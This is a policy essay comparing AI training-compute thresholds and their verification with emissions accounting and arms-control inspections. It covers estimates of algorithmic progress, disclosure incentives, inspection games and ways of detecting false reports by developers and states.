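The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It treats better algorithms as if they enlarged the model and its training data by a steady percentage each year, and estimates that percentage from the 231 models. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and assumes that all developers were equally good at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the estimate, calls that assumption "clearly false" and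 says it could make the result badly wrong.

Ho and colleagues get 6 because they measure success on tests of ability, and their result depends heavily on how much of the progress they attribute to compute. They estimated the effect of compute from three generations of Meta's Llama models. The first two imply a g of 5 and 4, while the third implies 20, because extra compute seemed to help less in that generation and better methods had to account for more of the progress. The full range across the three is 1 to 50. They also left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model, because part of the compute behind such a model went into the stronger one.

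The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the smallest training run that achieves a given score has shrunk. The median across score levels is 16 times a year, and a weighted average gives almost 60. Estimates for individual levels range from about 2 to about 30,000, and a critic in the comments on the full post took this as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute largely explained the result. The author reran the analysis without them and still got a median of 16, though the average fell to 44. The critic eventually agreed that 3 times a year was too low for this kind of progress.

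This "catch-up" rate matters more to a verifier, because a threshold is meant to catch anyone who builds a dangerous model, including latecomers who copy the pioneers or train on their outputs. But if an agreement kept the strongest models from being built, or kept their outputs away from other developers, latecomers would lose some of their advantage and g would probably fall.

Scale is another source of disagreement. Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt old and new language models at small size to find where the gains came from. Most of the refinements since 2017 that they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two each, and by less than ten together. The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with Transformers, the design behind current language models, and it grew with the size of the run. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM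 to meet a loose standard of performance, and 29 times less to meet a stricter one. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, the switch accounts for a factor of about 350. They estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times from 2012 to 2023, or a factor of about 2.1 a year, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies 22,000 times over the same period.

If they are right, an improvement that helps a company with a giant cluster may do little for somebody with a few chips, and getting the same capabilities from a single graphics card becomes much harder. They also think that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress, which would help anyone trying to enforce such limits. The evidence is thin, though, because they ran their experiments at a scale many thousands of times smaller than that of 2023 models and did not test the training methods that have become important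 since.

Better data may matter as much as better algorithms. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes small experiments in September 2026 that compared improvements in models since 2019 with improvements in training text. Most of the progress seemed to come from the text, although the write-up warns against a naive reading. Anyone who obtains the file containing a good dataset can use it straight away.

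*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that, after allowing for better hardware, the price of running open models at a fixed score on hard science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. This is close to the old pre-training figure, but it measures the cost of using a model, not making one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the numbers in a similar set of matching figures measure different things.

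| Estimate | What falls | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training compute, reconstructed from small experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training compute for equally good text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 3 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Price of running open models at a fixed score, net of hardware | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) |
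| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for equal ability at the frontier, without distilled models | 6 (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | All training compute, as one author's best guess | 10 (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Smallest training run that reaches a given score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

Epoch AI's author says his estimate is a guess that might change from day to day. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in two years at the lower end of his range, or 4 × 10^22 at the upper end. A regulator could not use that range to choose a sensible threshold for two years ahead.

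### What a single total hides

Regulators could account for better pre-training by lowering their thresholds from time to time. In 2025 writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter argued that this would not be enough, because developers have also changed the kinds of training they do. Pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, but developers have since found other ways to use that compute.

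Some kinds of training add far more capability per operation than others. OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, with extra training that used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics.

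On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 scores 2.28. At their average slope, a developer who relied on more pre-training alone would have needed about 21 times the compute to gain as much. OpenAI apparently added less than 10 per cent, which would have barely changed a regulator's total. Part of the gain, however, comes from the extra compute o1 uses when answering, which a training threshold doesn't count either.

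These 2025 figures cover models from 2024, but later evidence points the same way. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so all its gains over 18 months came from training done after pre-training. This is an analyst firm's claim, not a disclosure by OpenAI. OpenAI did scale up pre-training for GPT-4.5, but the model's release in February 2025 was widely considered a disappointment, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Ho and colleagues place it slightly below o1-mini, a small reasoning model.

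The usual total also leaves out some of the compute that developers use. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model, so a regulator who counts only the student's training misses the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute. Models can also write training text for other models. Epoch AI estimates that generating such text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The European rules count that compute, but the American executive order of 2023, since revoked, did not. Neither counted the compute used to train separate models that grade another model's answers.

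Emissions accounting has a superficially similar problem with imports. When Britain buys Chinese steel, China's inventory includes the emissions from making it, and reselling the steel causes no further furnace emissions. But the compute used to train a teacher model can go on to improve any number of student models, and the developer of each may report using little compute.

Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers also point to gains made after training. A company can connect a model to a web browser, a code editor or a database and let it work in repeated steps. Their example is Claude Code, which Anthropic made by building such tools around an existing model. These additions let the product do much more without changing the model's training compute.

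### From capability to risk

Even a perfect measure of capability would not be a measure of risk. A model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, so the danger depends on who gets it first and how fast people repair the flaws. Heim and Koessler list several such factors, including how many people want to misuse AI and how well a society's institutions would cope with an attack, none of which depends on how a developer trained the model.

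For some harms, it is unclear whether more compute raises or lowers the risk, whereas another tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick, but people will also rely on it for more important work, so its failures will do more harm. Heim and Koessler think nobody can yet tell which effect is larger.

A single capability score also averages skills that may pose very different risks. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better at programming than expected from their overall scores and worse on a test with images, while Google's showed the opposite pattern. A model could be dangerous because of one skill even if it is mediocre at the rest. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute may be risky, and they leave these partly to other laws.

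### The case for counting anyway

In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler, writing partly in reply, argue that she misjudged what thresholds are for. They want a compute threshold to act as a first filter that picks out a few models for closer inspection and lets the great majority pass. They think tests of a model should then mostly determine what its developer has to do about its risks.

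Regulators use crude filters like this elsewhere. The European Union's rules for very large online platforms apply from 45 million monthly users, though nobody thinks a platform becomes harmful at exactly that number. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological assessment only if it does. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger milder requirements. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer loses some time on notices and tests.

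Compute has practical advantages as a proxy for risk. A developer can estimate it before training starts, which no one can do with the results of a capability test. It also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, on an optimistic assumption about chip prices, so a threshold at that level doesn't affect universities and small companies. And with the same methods, a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold gets a weaker model.

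There is fairly good evidence that the most capable models tend to use the most compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period it covers. Improvements shared by all developers contributed a factor of 7.5. But the compute needed for a given capability differed by a factor of up to 61 between developers, and these differences mattered most for small, cheap models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. A filter based on compute is therefore likely to catch the first model that reaches a new level of capability, but much less likely to catch the ones that follow.

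A compute threshold still gives regulators useful warning. If the first model above it turns out to be dangerous, they know that the same capability will later take less compute, and roughly how long they have. If the compute required falls by a factor of six each year (g = 6), they would have 15 months before it reached a tenth of the original amount.

Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute has dated. They gave it because later training usually added around 1 per cent, and at most about 14 per cent, in the large models they knew of. They foresaw that pre-training might become less important, but expected any such change to be gradual. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 later the same year. A threshold that ignored reasoning training today would miss one of the main sources of new capability, so the European approach of adding everything up looks better, even though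 it gives every operation the same weight.

### Why a compute permit is not like a carbon permit

Despite this criticism, compute can still serve as a first filter, provided that somebody revises the threshold and tests the models that cross it. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers similarly think compute can still show which models deserve scrutiny, though perhaps less reliably as training changes. A country's chip count still gives a sound upper limit on how many operations it can perform, but what those operations could produce depends on the current value of g.

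A treaty that banned runs above a fixed size would face a bigger problem. Just to keep the same capability out of reach, governments would have to cut the limit tenfold every 25 months with g at 3, or every 10 months with g at 16. Each cut would subject more companies with harmless projects to the treaty and add more sites to inspect.

A tradable cap on training compute requires a stronger assumption, that units are interchangeable. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whether a power company emits it or sells the allowance to a steelmaker, but the effect of a compute permit depends on who uses it. If ten developers hold permits for 10^25 FLOP each and sell them all to an eleventh, the buyer can train one model with 10^26 FLOP. The total stays within the cap, but the model is more capable than any the ten could have trained separately with the same methods.

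Trade would tend to move permits to the developers who get the most capability from each operation, because they can usually afford to pay the most. Some developers need 61 times less compute than others for the same result. In a carbon market, trading lets firms keep within the cap at the lowest cost without raising emissions. In a compute market, it would raise the capability of what developers build under the cap, which is fine for the economy but the opposite of what a safety regulator wants. This objection doesn't apply to Bornstein and Bedi's main purpose, saving electricity, because every operation uses electricity whatever the model can do.

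Saving permits causes a further problem. A European company that saves a carbon allowance for two years can still emit only one tonne with it, and the delay does no extra harm because warming depends on cumulative emissions. If g is 6, a developer who saved a compute permit for two years could use it to do what took 36 permits when the regulator issued it. Christoph's risk multiplier could correct for this in principle, but evaluators would have to keep updating it for each developer and each new training method.

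## Why is AI compute harder to disclose than national emissions?

To keep a threshold or a risk multiplier up to date, a regulator would need to know how developers currently train their models. Developers used to publish much of this information but now mostly keep it secret. By contrast, most governments let the United Nations post their emissions inventories publicly online.

### What a government gives away

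Most of the figures in a national emissions inventory were already public. Coal use, for example, comes from energy statistics that governments publish because utilities, traders and investors want them. The IPCC's default emission factors are also freely available, so a foreign analyst could do most of the carbon dioxide calculation without the inventory. The inventory is also about two years out of date when it appears, and it combines so many power stations, factories and farms that no single site stands out.

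A total may reveal individual companies' figures when a category has only a few sources. Suppose two companies make all of a country's adipic acid, a nylon ingredient whose production releases nitrous oxide. If the tables give the total output, either company can subtract its own to learn its competitor's. The code "C", for "confidential", is for such cases. A country may also protect business or military information by merging the category with others, which removes detail but keeps the emissions in the national total.

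Military fuel is a more serious exception. The IPCC's guidelines put it in a leftover category called "non-specified", and countries exclude fuel used in multilateral operations under the UN Charter from their totals. The Paris rules don't require a separate figure for the armed forces. Some countries report one, while others report part of it or include it in other categories. In 2022 two British organisations, Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, estimated that the world's militaries and their suppliers cause about 5.5 per cent of global emissions, but they had to extrapolate from the few countries with usable data. Much of this 5.5 per cent comes from making weapons and supplies, which inventories count under industry.

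Governments become reluctant to disclose fuel figures that reveal something about their armed forces. But the damage to the accounts is limited, because fuel that an air force buys at home is still part of the national supply, and the reference approach counts it even if the air force appears in no table.

The United States has stopped cooperating with international emissions reporting, for reasons that have little to do with secrecy. It submitted its first biennial report in December 2024, under President Biden. In April 2025, under President Trump, it missed the deadline for its annual inventory, although the Environmental Protection Agency had compiled one. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained the inventory through a freedom of information request and published it that May. In January 2026 the country left the Paris Agreement, and Trump ordered its withdrawal from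 the underlying climate convention, which takes effect a year after formal notice. Leaving only the Paris Agreement would not end the duty to report, because the convention requires developed countries to submit an inventory every year. The World Resources Institute notes that a country outside the agreement may use the Paris rules to prepare that inventory.

This gap is bad for the reporting system, but it hides very little, because the US government's energy statisticians have long published estimates of the country's carbon dioxide emissions from fuel, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

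### What a developer gives away

A model's training compute looks like an equally harmless number, but a competitor can get a lot out of it. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^26 FLOP, and a competitor guesses that it used 20 fragments of text per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann's team recommended in 2022. At six operations per parameter per fragment:

6 × N × 20N = 10^26, so N ≈ 0.9 trillion parameters, trained on about 18 trillion fragments

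If the true ratio is 100, the model has only about 0.4 trillion parameters, so a guess that is wrong by a factor of five makes the size estimate wrong by a little over a factor of two. Size largely determines what a model costs to run, so the competitor can now roughly estimate its rival's cost per query. Many current models use only some of their parameters on each fragment, and for these the calculation gives the number used. The estimate is less accurate if the developer includes later stages of training in the same total.

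Declaring a training run in advance also reveals its schedule. A developer that reports a start date, 30,000 chips and a planned total of 10^26 FLOP has effectively announced that its next model will finish its main training in about three months.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay in the defence magazine *War on the Rocks*, gives the most detailed account of what a state would give away. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set size in advance and let monitors follow it. To confirm that a declared run stayed below its limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, what passes over the network and what the training job consists of. Daley thinks the answers could show the monitor how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are,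 which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

A government could exempt its security sites from disclosure, but the list of exemptions would show a rival where to look. Leaving the sites off every list would not help much if the rival tracked how many chips the country had acquired, because the gap between that number and the declared total would be a fair estimate of the chips at secret sites.

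A country can include its air force's emissions in a national total without reporting them separately, and the total is still useful because it is what matters to the climate. But if a government merged a secret training run into a national total for compute, it would hide what the agreement was meant to reveal. Combining figures also protects companies less than it does in most emissions categories, because a national figure for runs above 10^26 FLOP might cover only three or four developers. This is close to the problem with adipic acid, which has only two makers.

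### From publication to silence

Developers were once more open about compute. In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count (175 billion), amount of training text (300 billion tokens) and training compute (3.14 × 10^23 FLOP). In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety.

Companies that publish their model weights have been more open about training compute. Meta put the training compute of its largest Llama 3.1 model at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in July 2024, and that December DeepSeek reported the chip-hours used to train its V3 model. These companies also had less to lose by disclosing compute, since anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters.

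The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, tracks what developers disclose. The average company scored 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in the December 2025 edition, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because the researchers changed many of the questions. They found companies especially secretive about training data and training compute. Outsiders now have to estimate the training compute of closed models, as Epoch AI did with o1.

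Regulators may know more about AI compute than the public does. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose model passes the compute threshold must notify the European Commission, and confidentiality rules protect the information it submits, as they do in reviews under the Paris Agreement. Confidential disclosure works when the company trusts the regulator or has no choice. It is much harder to arrange when the information would go to a rival government.

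### Enough access to convince, but not enough to harm

Political scientists have studied this problem in arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why two rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though an agreement can give them the same balance of power as an arms race for less money. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in, so Coe and Vaynman ask why it refuses.

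They argue that inspections reveal more than whether a country is complying. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. A deal therefore has to allow enough access to catch cheating without teaching the other side so much that it would rather use the knowledge than keep the agreement.

They set this out as a game between a state that might arm and a state that monitors it. In each period, a secret attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ. Write S for what the two sides together save by having a deal, and G for what the cheater gains if it succeeds. Leaving out a discount for delay, the arming state will comply if:

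[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the most the cheater can lose, since the other party withdraws its rewards when it detects the attempt or when the new weapon appears. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. With invented values of S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the detection rate must be at least 44 per cent if an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, and at least 76 per cent if the chance is 15 per cent.

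More access raises τ, but it may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of access, that state would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned. If that level corresponds to a detection rate of 60 per cent, the two sides can make a deal in the first case but not in the second. Where access reveals nothing useful, this limit doesn't apply, and in Coe and Vaynman's model a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

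There is almost no limit to how much a country can safely disclose about its national emissions. A rival that learns how much methane New Zealand's cows produce gains no military advantage. AI compute is likely to require more disclosure, and that disclosure is riskier. As algorithms become more efficient, a secret training run needs fewer chips and is more likely to succeed, so an agreement needs a higher detection rate. The access needed to achieve that rate exposes training methods and security sites.

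Coe and Vaynman test the argument on real negotiations. Iraq had given up its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for concealing the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspecting either would have shown inspectors how to get past his bodyguards, while the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials mostly took his refusals as a sign that he had something to hide.

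A state may also want to hide weakness. In the early 1930s Britain's Admiralty opposed inspections because they might show how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers feared that France would then stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. A government with fewer or less reliable AI chips than its rivals assumed would have the same reason to oppose a compute declaration. Battleships were easier to limit because they took years to build and spies could watch the work from outside the shipyard. A large data centre is also visible from outside, but seeing it doesn't reveal what it is computing.

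The trade-off between verification and secrecy can ease. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower access, including a sensor at one factory that distinguished banned missiles from others without revealing their design. In a later book, Vaynman adds that political upheaval at home can push rivals into agreements, including some with intensive verification that they accept as a calculated risk.

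### Three inspections or seven

The best-known dispute over inspections took place between 1958 and 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Distant instruments could detect a test in the air or the sea, but the seismic waves from an underground test can look like those of an earthquake, so inspectors might have to visit the site to tell which it was.

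The number of inspections needed depended on how many tremors the instruments could not identify. Richards and Zavales (1996) report in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that, at a 1958 conference of experts, the Soviets estimated about 20 unidentified tremors a year and the Americans about 100, for a monitoring network that was never built. In 1960 the Americans asked for 20 inspections a year and the Soviets offered three, according to a chronology in Time. The Soviets withdrew their offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

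A dispute over what was said in informal meetings then made matters worse. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of its records from the period, the Soviets believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told them he would settle for two to four on-site inspections a year. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and no interpreter had been present. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the offer that Dean denied making. The Americans came down to seven in February 1963, and neither side moved further.

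The difference between three and seven inspections could have settled little, because neither number could make anyone sure of catching a single hidden test. If the Soviets hid one test among 100 unidentified tremors a year and inspectors picked sites at random, seven inspections would have a 7 per cent chance of finding it and three would have a 3 per cent chance. With only 20 tremors, the chances would be 35 and 15 per cent. Choosing the most suspicious sites would improve the odds but would not guarantee success. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. Khrushchev's frequent claim that more than three inspections would amount to spying was also a judgement.

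When the final test-ban talks opened in July 1963, Khrushchev refused all inspections. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where they could be detected without on-site inspections, but still allowed them underground. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

Richards and Zavales note that by the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground nuclear tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Better instruments outside a testing country had reduced the need for access inside it, but too late for the 1963 treaty. Nobody has yet found an equivalent of the seismograph for AI training runs. Satellites and power lines can reveal a data center and how busy it is, but not what it is computing.

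### Silos, fermenters and chips

This trade-off is much worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the differences with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on how the technology looks, how people make and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Monitors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they learn more that is unrelated to their task when integration is high.

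They assessed 24 kinds of weapon technology on this basis. From about 1970, long-range missiles had the best prospects for agreement. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights, so when the United States proposed freezing missile numbers in 1964, it also demanded extensive inspections, which the Soviets refused. Later, missiles went into hardened silos while space rockets kept their large, well-known launch centres. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could easily tell the two apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

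Coe and Vaynman instead attribute the same success to better satellites. If they are right, governments that want to verify AI can mostly wait for better sensors. But if the agreement became possible because the missiles themselves became easier to recognise, governments might also make AI easier to verify by changing how they build and use it, for example by keeping military clusters apart from commercial ones.

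Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology since 1953 in a "dead zone", where most agreements fail because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is closely tied to other activities. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the site that houses it may hold many trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but still has no international verification system. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since one enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb, but the technology has few uses and is usually kept separate from other activities. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they did not expect inspectors to learn much about the rest of the country's defences, and West Germany later accepted inspections.

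Vaynman and Volpe don't discuss emissions, but their variables can be applied to them. Hardly anything is more integrated than fuel, which both households and militaries use. That alone would predict trouble with disclosure. Emissions avoid most of this trouble because the Paris system doesn't prohibit any particular kind of emission, so reviewers can work from totals and rarely need to see how a particular site uses its fuel. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts that agreements on technologies of this type will restrict inspections, and the Paris rules do let a country refuse a visit.

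| | Can an observer tell permitted from prohibited use? | How widely do people use it? | What states have agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos, from about 1970 | Yes | Narrowly | Limits that each side checked by satellite |
| Biotechnology, since 1953 | Hardly | Very widely in civilian life | A ban without a verification system |
| National emissions | No need, since every tonne counts | Almost everywhere | Public totals, with visits only by consent |
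| AI clusters | The site is visible but its work is not | Widely, and more each year | No limits so far |

The study did not include AI among its 24 technologies because it left out components such as microprocessors. Vaynman and Volpe discuss AI only in their conclusion, where they expect attempts to control its military uses to fail for the same reasons as attempts to control technologies in the dead zone. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with AI rather than what they possess, but admit that violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

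Daley is a little more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe. He places large clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, because they are industrial installations that need chips, power and cooling from a few suppliers. They disagree partly because Vaynman and Volpe are thinking of algorithms inside military systems, while Daley is thinking of the buildings where developers train models. His placement seems right for an agreement that limits how many chips a country has. If the agreement covers what the chips are doing, a data centre looks much more like biotechnology.

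### Better analysis also finds more secrets

Technology loosened the trade-off for underground tests by letting monitors learn more from less, but it may not do the same for AI. Daley says that satellites and automated analysis can replace some visits, though the same analysis can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless when the inspected state handed it over.

Suppose a developer reports only how busy its cluster was each week. For ten weeks the figure varies around 60 per cent, for the next fourteen it stays at 98, and then it drops. An analyst who knows when the company released its last few models can probably tell that it has trained another and guess the release date. Daley gives similar examples. A series of aggregate reports may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a record of outages may show how reliable a country's computing infrastructure is. Even a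 narrow report can help a rival work out a development schedule when combined with power use, satellite images, job adverts and scientific papers.

The rival can also keep the data and reanalyze it with better tools in ten years. A cautious government will therefore judge the risk of a report by the most that anyone might ever learn from it. It will disclose less, so the other side will be less certain and inclined to ask for more. Politicians who dislike the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard that requires even more access. In Daley's view, a better monitoring tool can make an agreement harder to reach. He gives no example of this full cycle in AI, but its parts are familiar from the test-ban talks.

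This seems to conflict with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which Fist, Khan and colleagues published in August 2026 for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It recommends that leading AI companies publish much more about the science of AI progress and about how far they have automated their own research. Fist, Khan and colleagues consider the commercial and geopolitical risks manageable. Most or all leading companies in the United States and China probably know the industry-wide technical measures already, so publishing them would hardly change who is ahead. They cite GPT-3 and the scaling laws that Google published in 2022 as evidence that the industry used to publish this kind of information.

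The history of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, gives their premise some support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's work on Soviet spying against the project. Ord concludes that even with the same standard of security, the key ideas in AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. If so, developers lose less by publishing than they think. But a rival could learn a developer's ideas without learning its schedule or which of its buildings do military work.

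Fist and colleagues and Daley conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly have different figures in mind. Fist and colleagues are mainly talking about general measures, such as how capability rises with compute, which resemble a published emission factor. Daley is talking about records from particular sites, often while a run is in progress. Fist and colleagues do want details from individual companies about the automation of research. They accept that these details are commercially sensitive but argue that the public interest outweighs this, and they add that some information may be suitable only for the American government. They don't want a law to make companies publish the scientific figures, and would reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management and incident reports.

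Fist and colleagues make an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies don't yet know about. This is sensible for a country trying to stay ahead, but it removes some of the figures a regulator needs most. If a laboratory finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, every compute threshold in force becomes ten times too high for that laboratory, which has a strong reason to keep the method secret.

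## What changes when a report may be deceptive rather than mistaken?

A regulator can see that information is missing when a laboratory refuses to disclose a training method, but a false figure leaves no visible gap. Emissions reviewers often come across wrong figures and have good ways of dealing with them, but most of these methods assume that the person who supplied the figure was trying to get it right.

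### Why honest errors shrink in a total

Inventory compilers attach an uncertainty to each estimate. It is a percentage either way, wide enough that the true value should fall inside the range 95 per cent of the time. Paciornik, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainties*, a chapter of the IPCC's guidelines, give this formula for the uncertainty of a sum:

U_total = √[(U₁x₁)² + (U₂x₂)² + … + (Uₙxₙ)²] / |x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ|

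Each x is an estimate and each U is its percentage uncertainty. Suppose a country has ten sources that each emit 10 million tonnes, and each figure is uncertain by 20 per cent. Then:

√[10 × (20 × 10)²] / 100 ≈ 6.3 per cent

The total is much more certain than any of its parts because some of the ten estimates will be too high and others too low. With a hundred equal sources, the uncertainty would fall to 2 per cent. A national total can therefore be fairly reliable even if the figure for a particular landfill is unreliable.

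The formula is exact only if the errors are unrelated. If the reporter lowers every figure by 20 per cent, the total comes out at 80 million tonnes instead of 100 million. That error is about three times the stated uncertainty, and adding more sources doesn't reduce it.

Honest errors can also fail to cancel. If all ten estimates use the same emission factor and it is a fifth too low, the total will be a fifth too low. Paciornik and colleagues call this bias, and they want compilers to look for it before calculating any uncertainties. They warn that national statistics are often "precise but inaccurate", because the same people count in the same way each year and miss the same things. They recommend comparing the figures with related ones from elsewhere, such as the fuel that power stations report burning with the electricity they produce. This can expose a lie as well as a mistake, unless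 the liar controls both sets of figures.

An honest bias usually stays about the same from year to year, so it does little damage to a target for a percentage cut. If a country always misses a fifth of its emissions and the true total falls from 100 to 80 million tonnes, the reported total falls from 80 to 64 million, which is also a 20 per cent cut. A government that wanted to fake a cut would have to make its error grow over time, and doing so to meet the target would make the target worthless.

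Paciornik and colleagues also say that activity data tend to be more certain than emission factors because businesses and tax authorities often have financial reasons to keep accurate accounts of economic activity. Cloud computing has a similar incentive for accuracy, since a customer who pays by the GPU-hour will notice an inflated bill. But a developer that trains a model on its own chips has no customer to check the record.

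### Ten visits to a hundred sites

To catch a deliberate falsehood, somebody usually has to look behind the report. Suppose a country declares 100 data centres, inspectors visit 10 of them at random, and a visit always exposes a false record. If one site's record is false, the inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If ten are false, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × … × 81/91) ≈ 67 per cent

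| What the declaration hides | Chance of detection with 10 visits | With 25 visits | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false site | 10% | 25% | 100% |
| Ten false sites | 67% | 95% | 100% |
| One undeclared site | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Random site visits can expose widespread cheating, but they usually miss a single false record. They suit national emissions fairly well, because a country that wants to understate its total by a tenth will usually have to falsify the figures for many sites, or for a few very large ones. They are less suited to AI development, because a prohibited training run might need only one site.

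The emissions inspector also gets repeated chances to catch deception. A factory that under-reports its coal every year faces a new inspection draw each year, so the chance of catching it rises from 10 per cent in the first round to 41 per cent after five. The hypothetical training run of 30,000 chips takes 100 days, so it would be over before the second annual round.

In practice, inspectors don't always spot a false record when they visit a site. If they spot only half of the false records they see, the chance of catching a single false site falls to 5 per cent, and the chance of catching at least one of ten falls to about 41 per cent.

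Carbon markets can check every emitter rather than rely on luck. According to Dünnenberger and colleagues, outside verifiers in Quebec must visit each site at least once every three years, and officials then review the statements of all the roughly 130 emitters. Alberta has a smaller second check, in which contractors re-verify a few reports that the province selects by risk. Both governments find errors that the first verifiers missed. Inspecting all 100 declared data centres would also be feasible if the host country agreed.

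However, checking declared sites cannot reveal an undeclared one. A hidden factory may still be detectable from the fuel balance or, as in the CFC-11 case, in the air, but a balance of chips can show only that some are missing, not where they went.

### When does cheating pay?

Detection needn't be certain if the punishment is severe enough. In the simplest version of the deterrence argument, a party that cares only about its expected gain will not cheat if:

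chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter cheating, while at 67 per cent, one and a half times is enough. Coe and Vaynman's condition for arms agreements extends this calculation to include the chance that a secret attempt to arm will fail.

The gain from hiding emissions is fairly easy to estimate where emissions have a price. Xue's *China strengthens state control on carbon emissions trading* reports that companies had traded 440 million tonnes on China's national carbon market for 24.9 billion yuan by the end of 2023. That is about 57 yuan a tonne. If the coal plant from the earlier example hid a tenth of its 2.44 million tonnes, it would save about 14 million yuan, or roughly 2 million dollars. The saving is worth having, but a regulator can easily set a larger fine.

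A government that falsifies its national inventory under the Paris Agreement gains even less. It faces no fine for missing its target, so false figures would mainly protect its reputation. It would gain more from false figures if it sold emission reductions to other countries.

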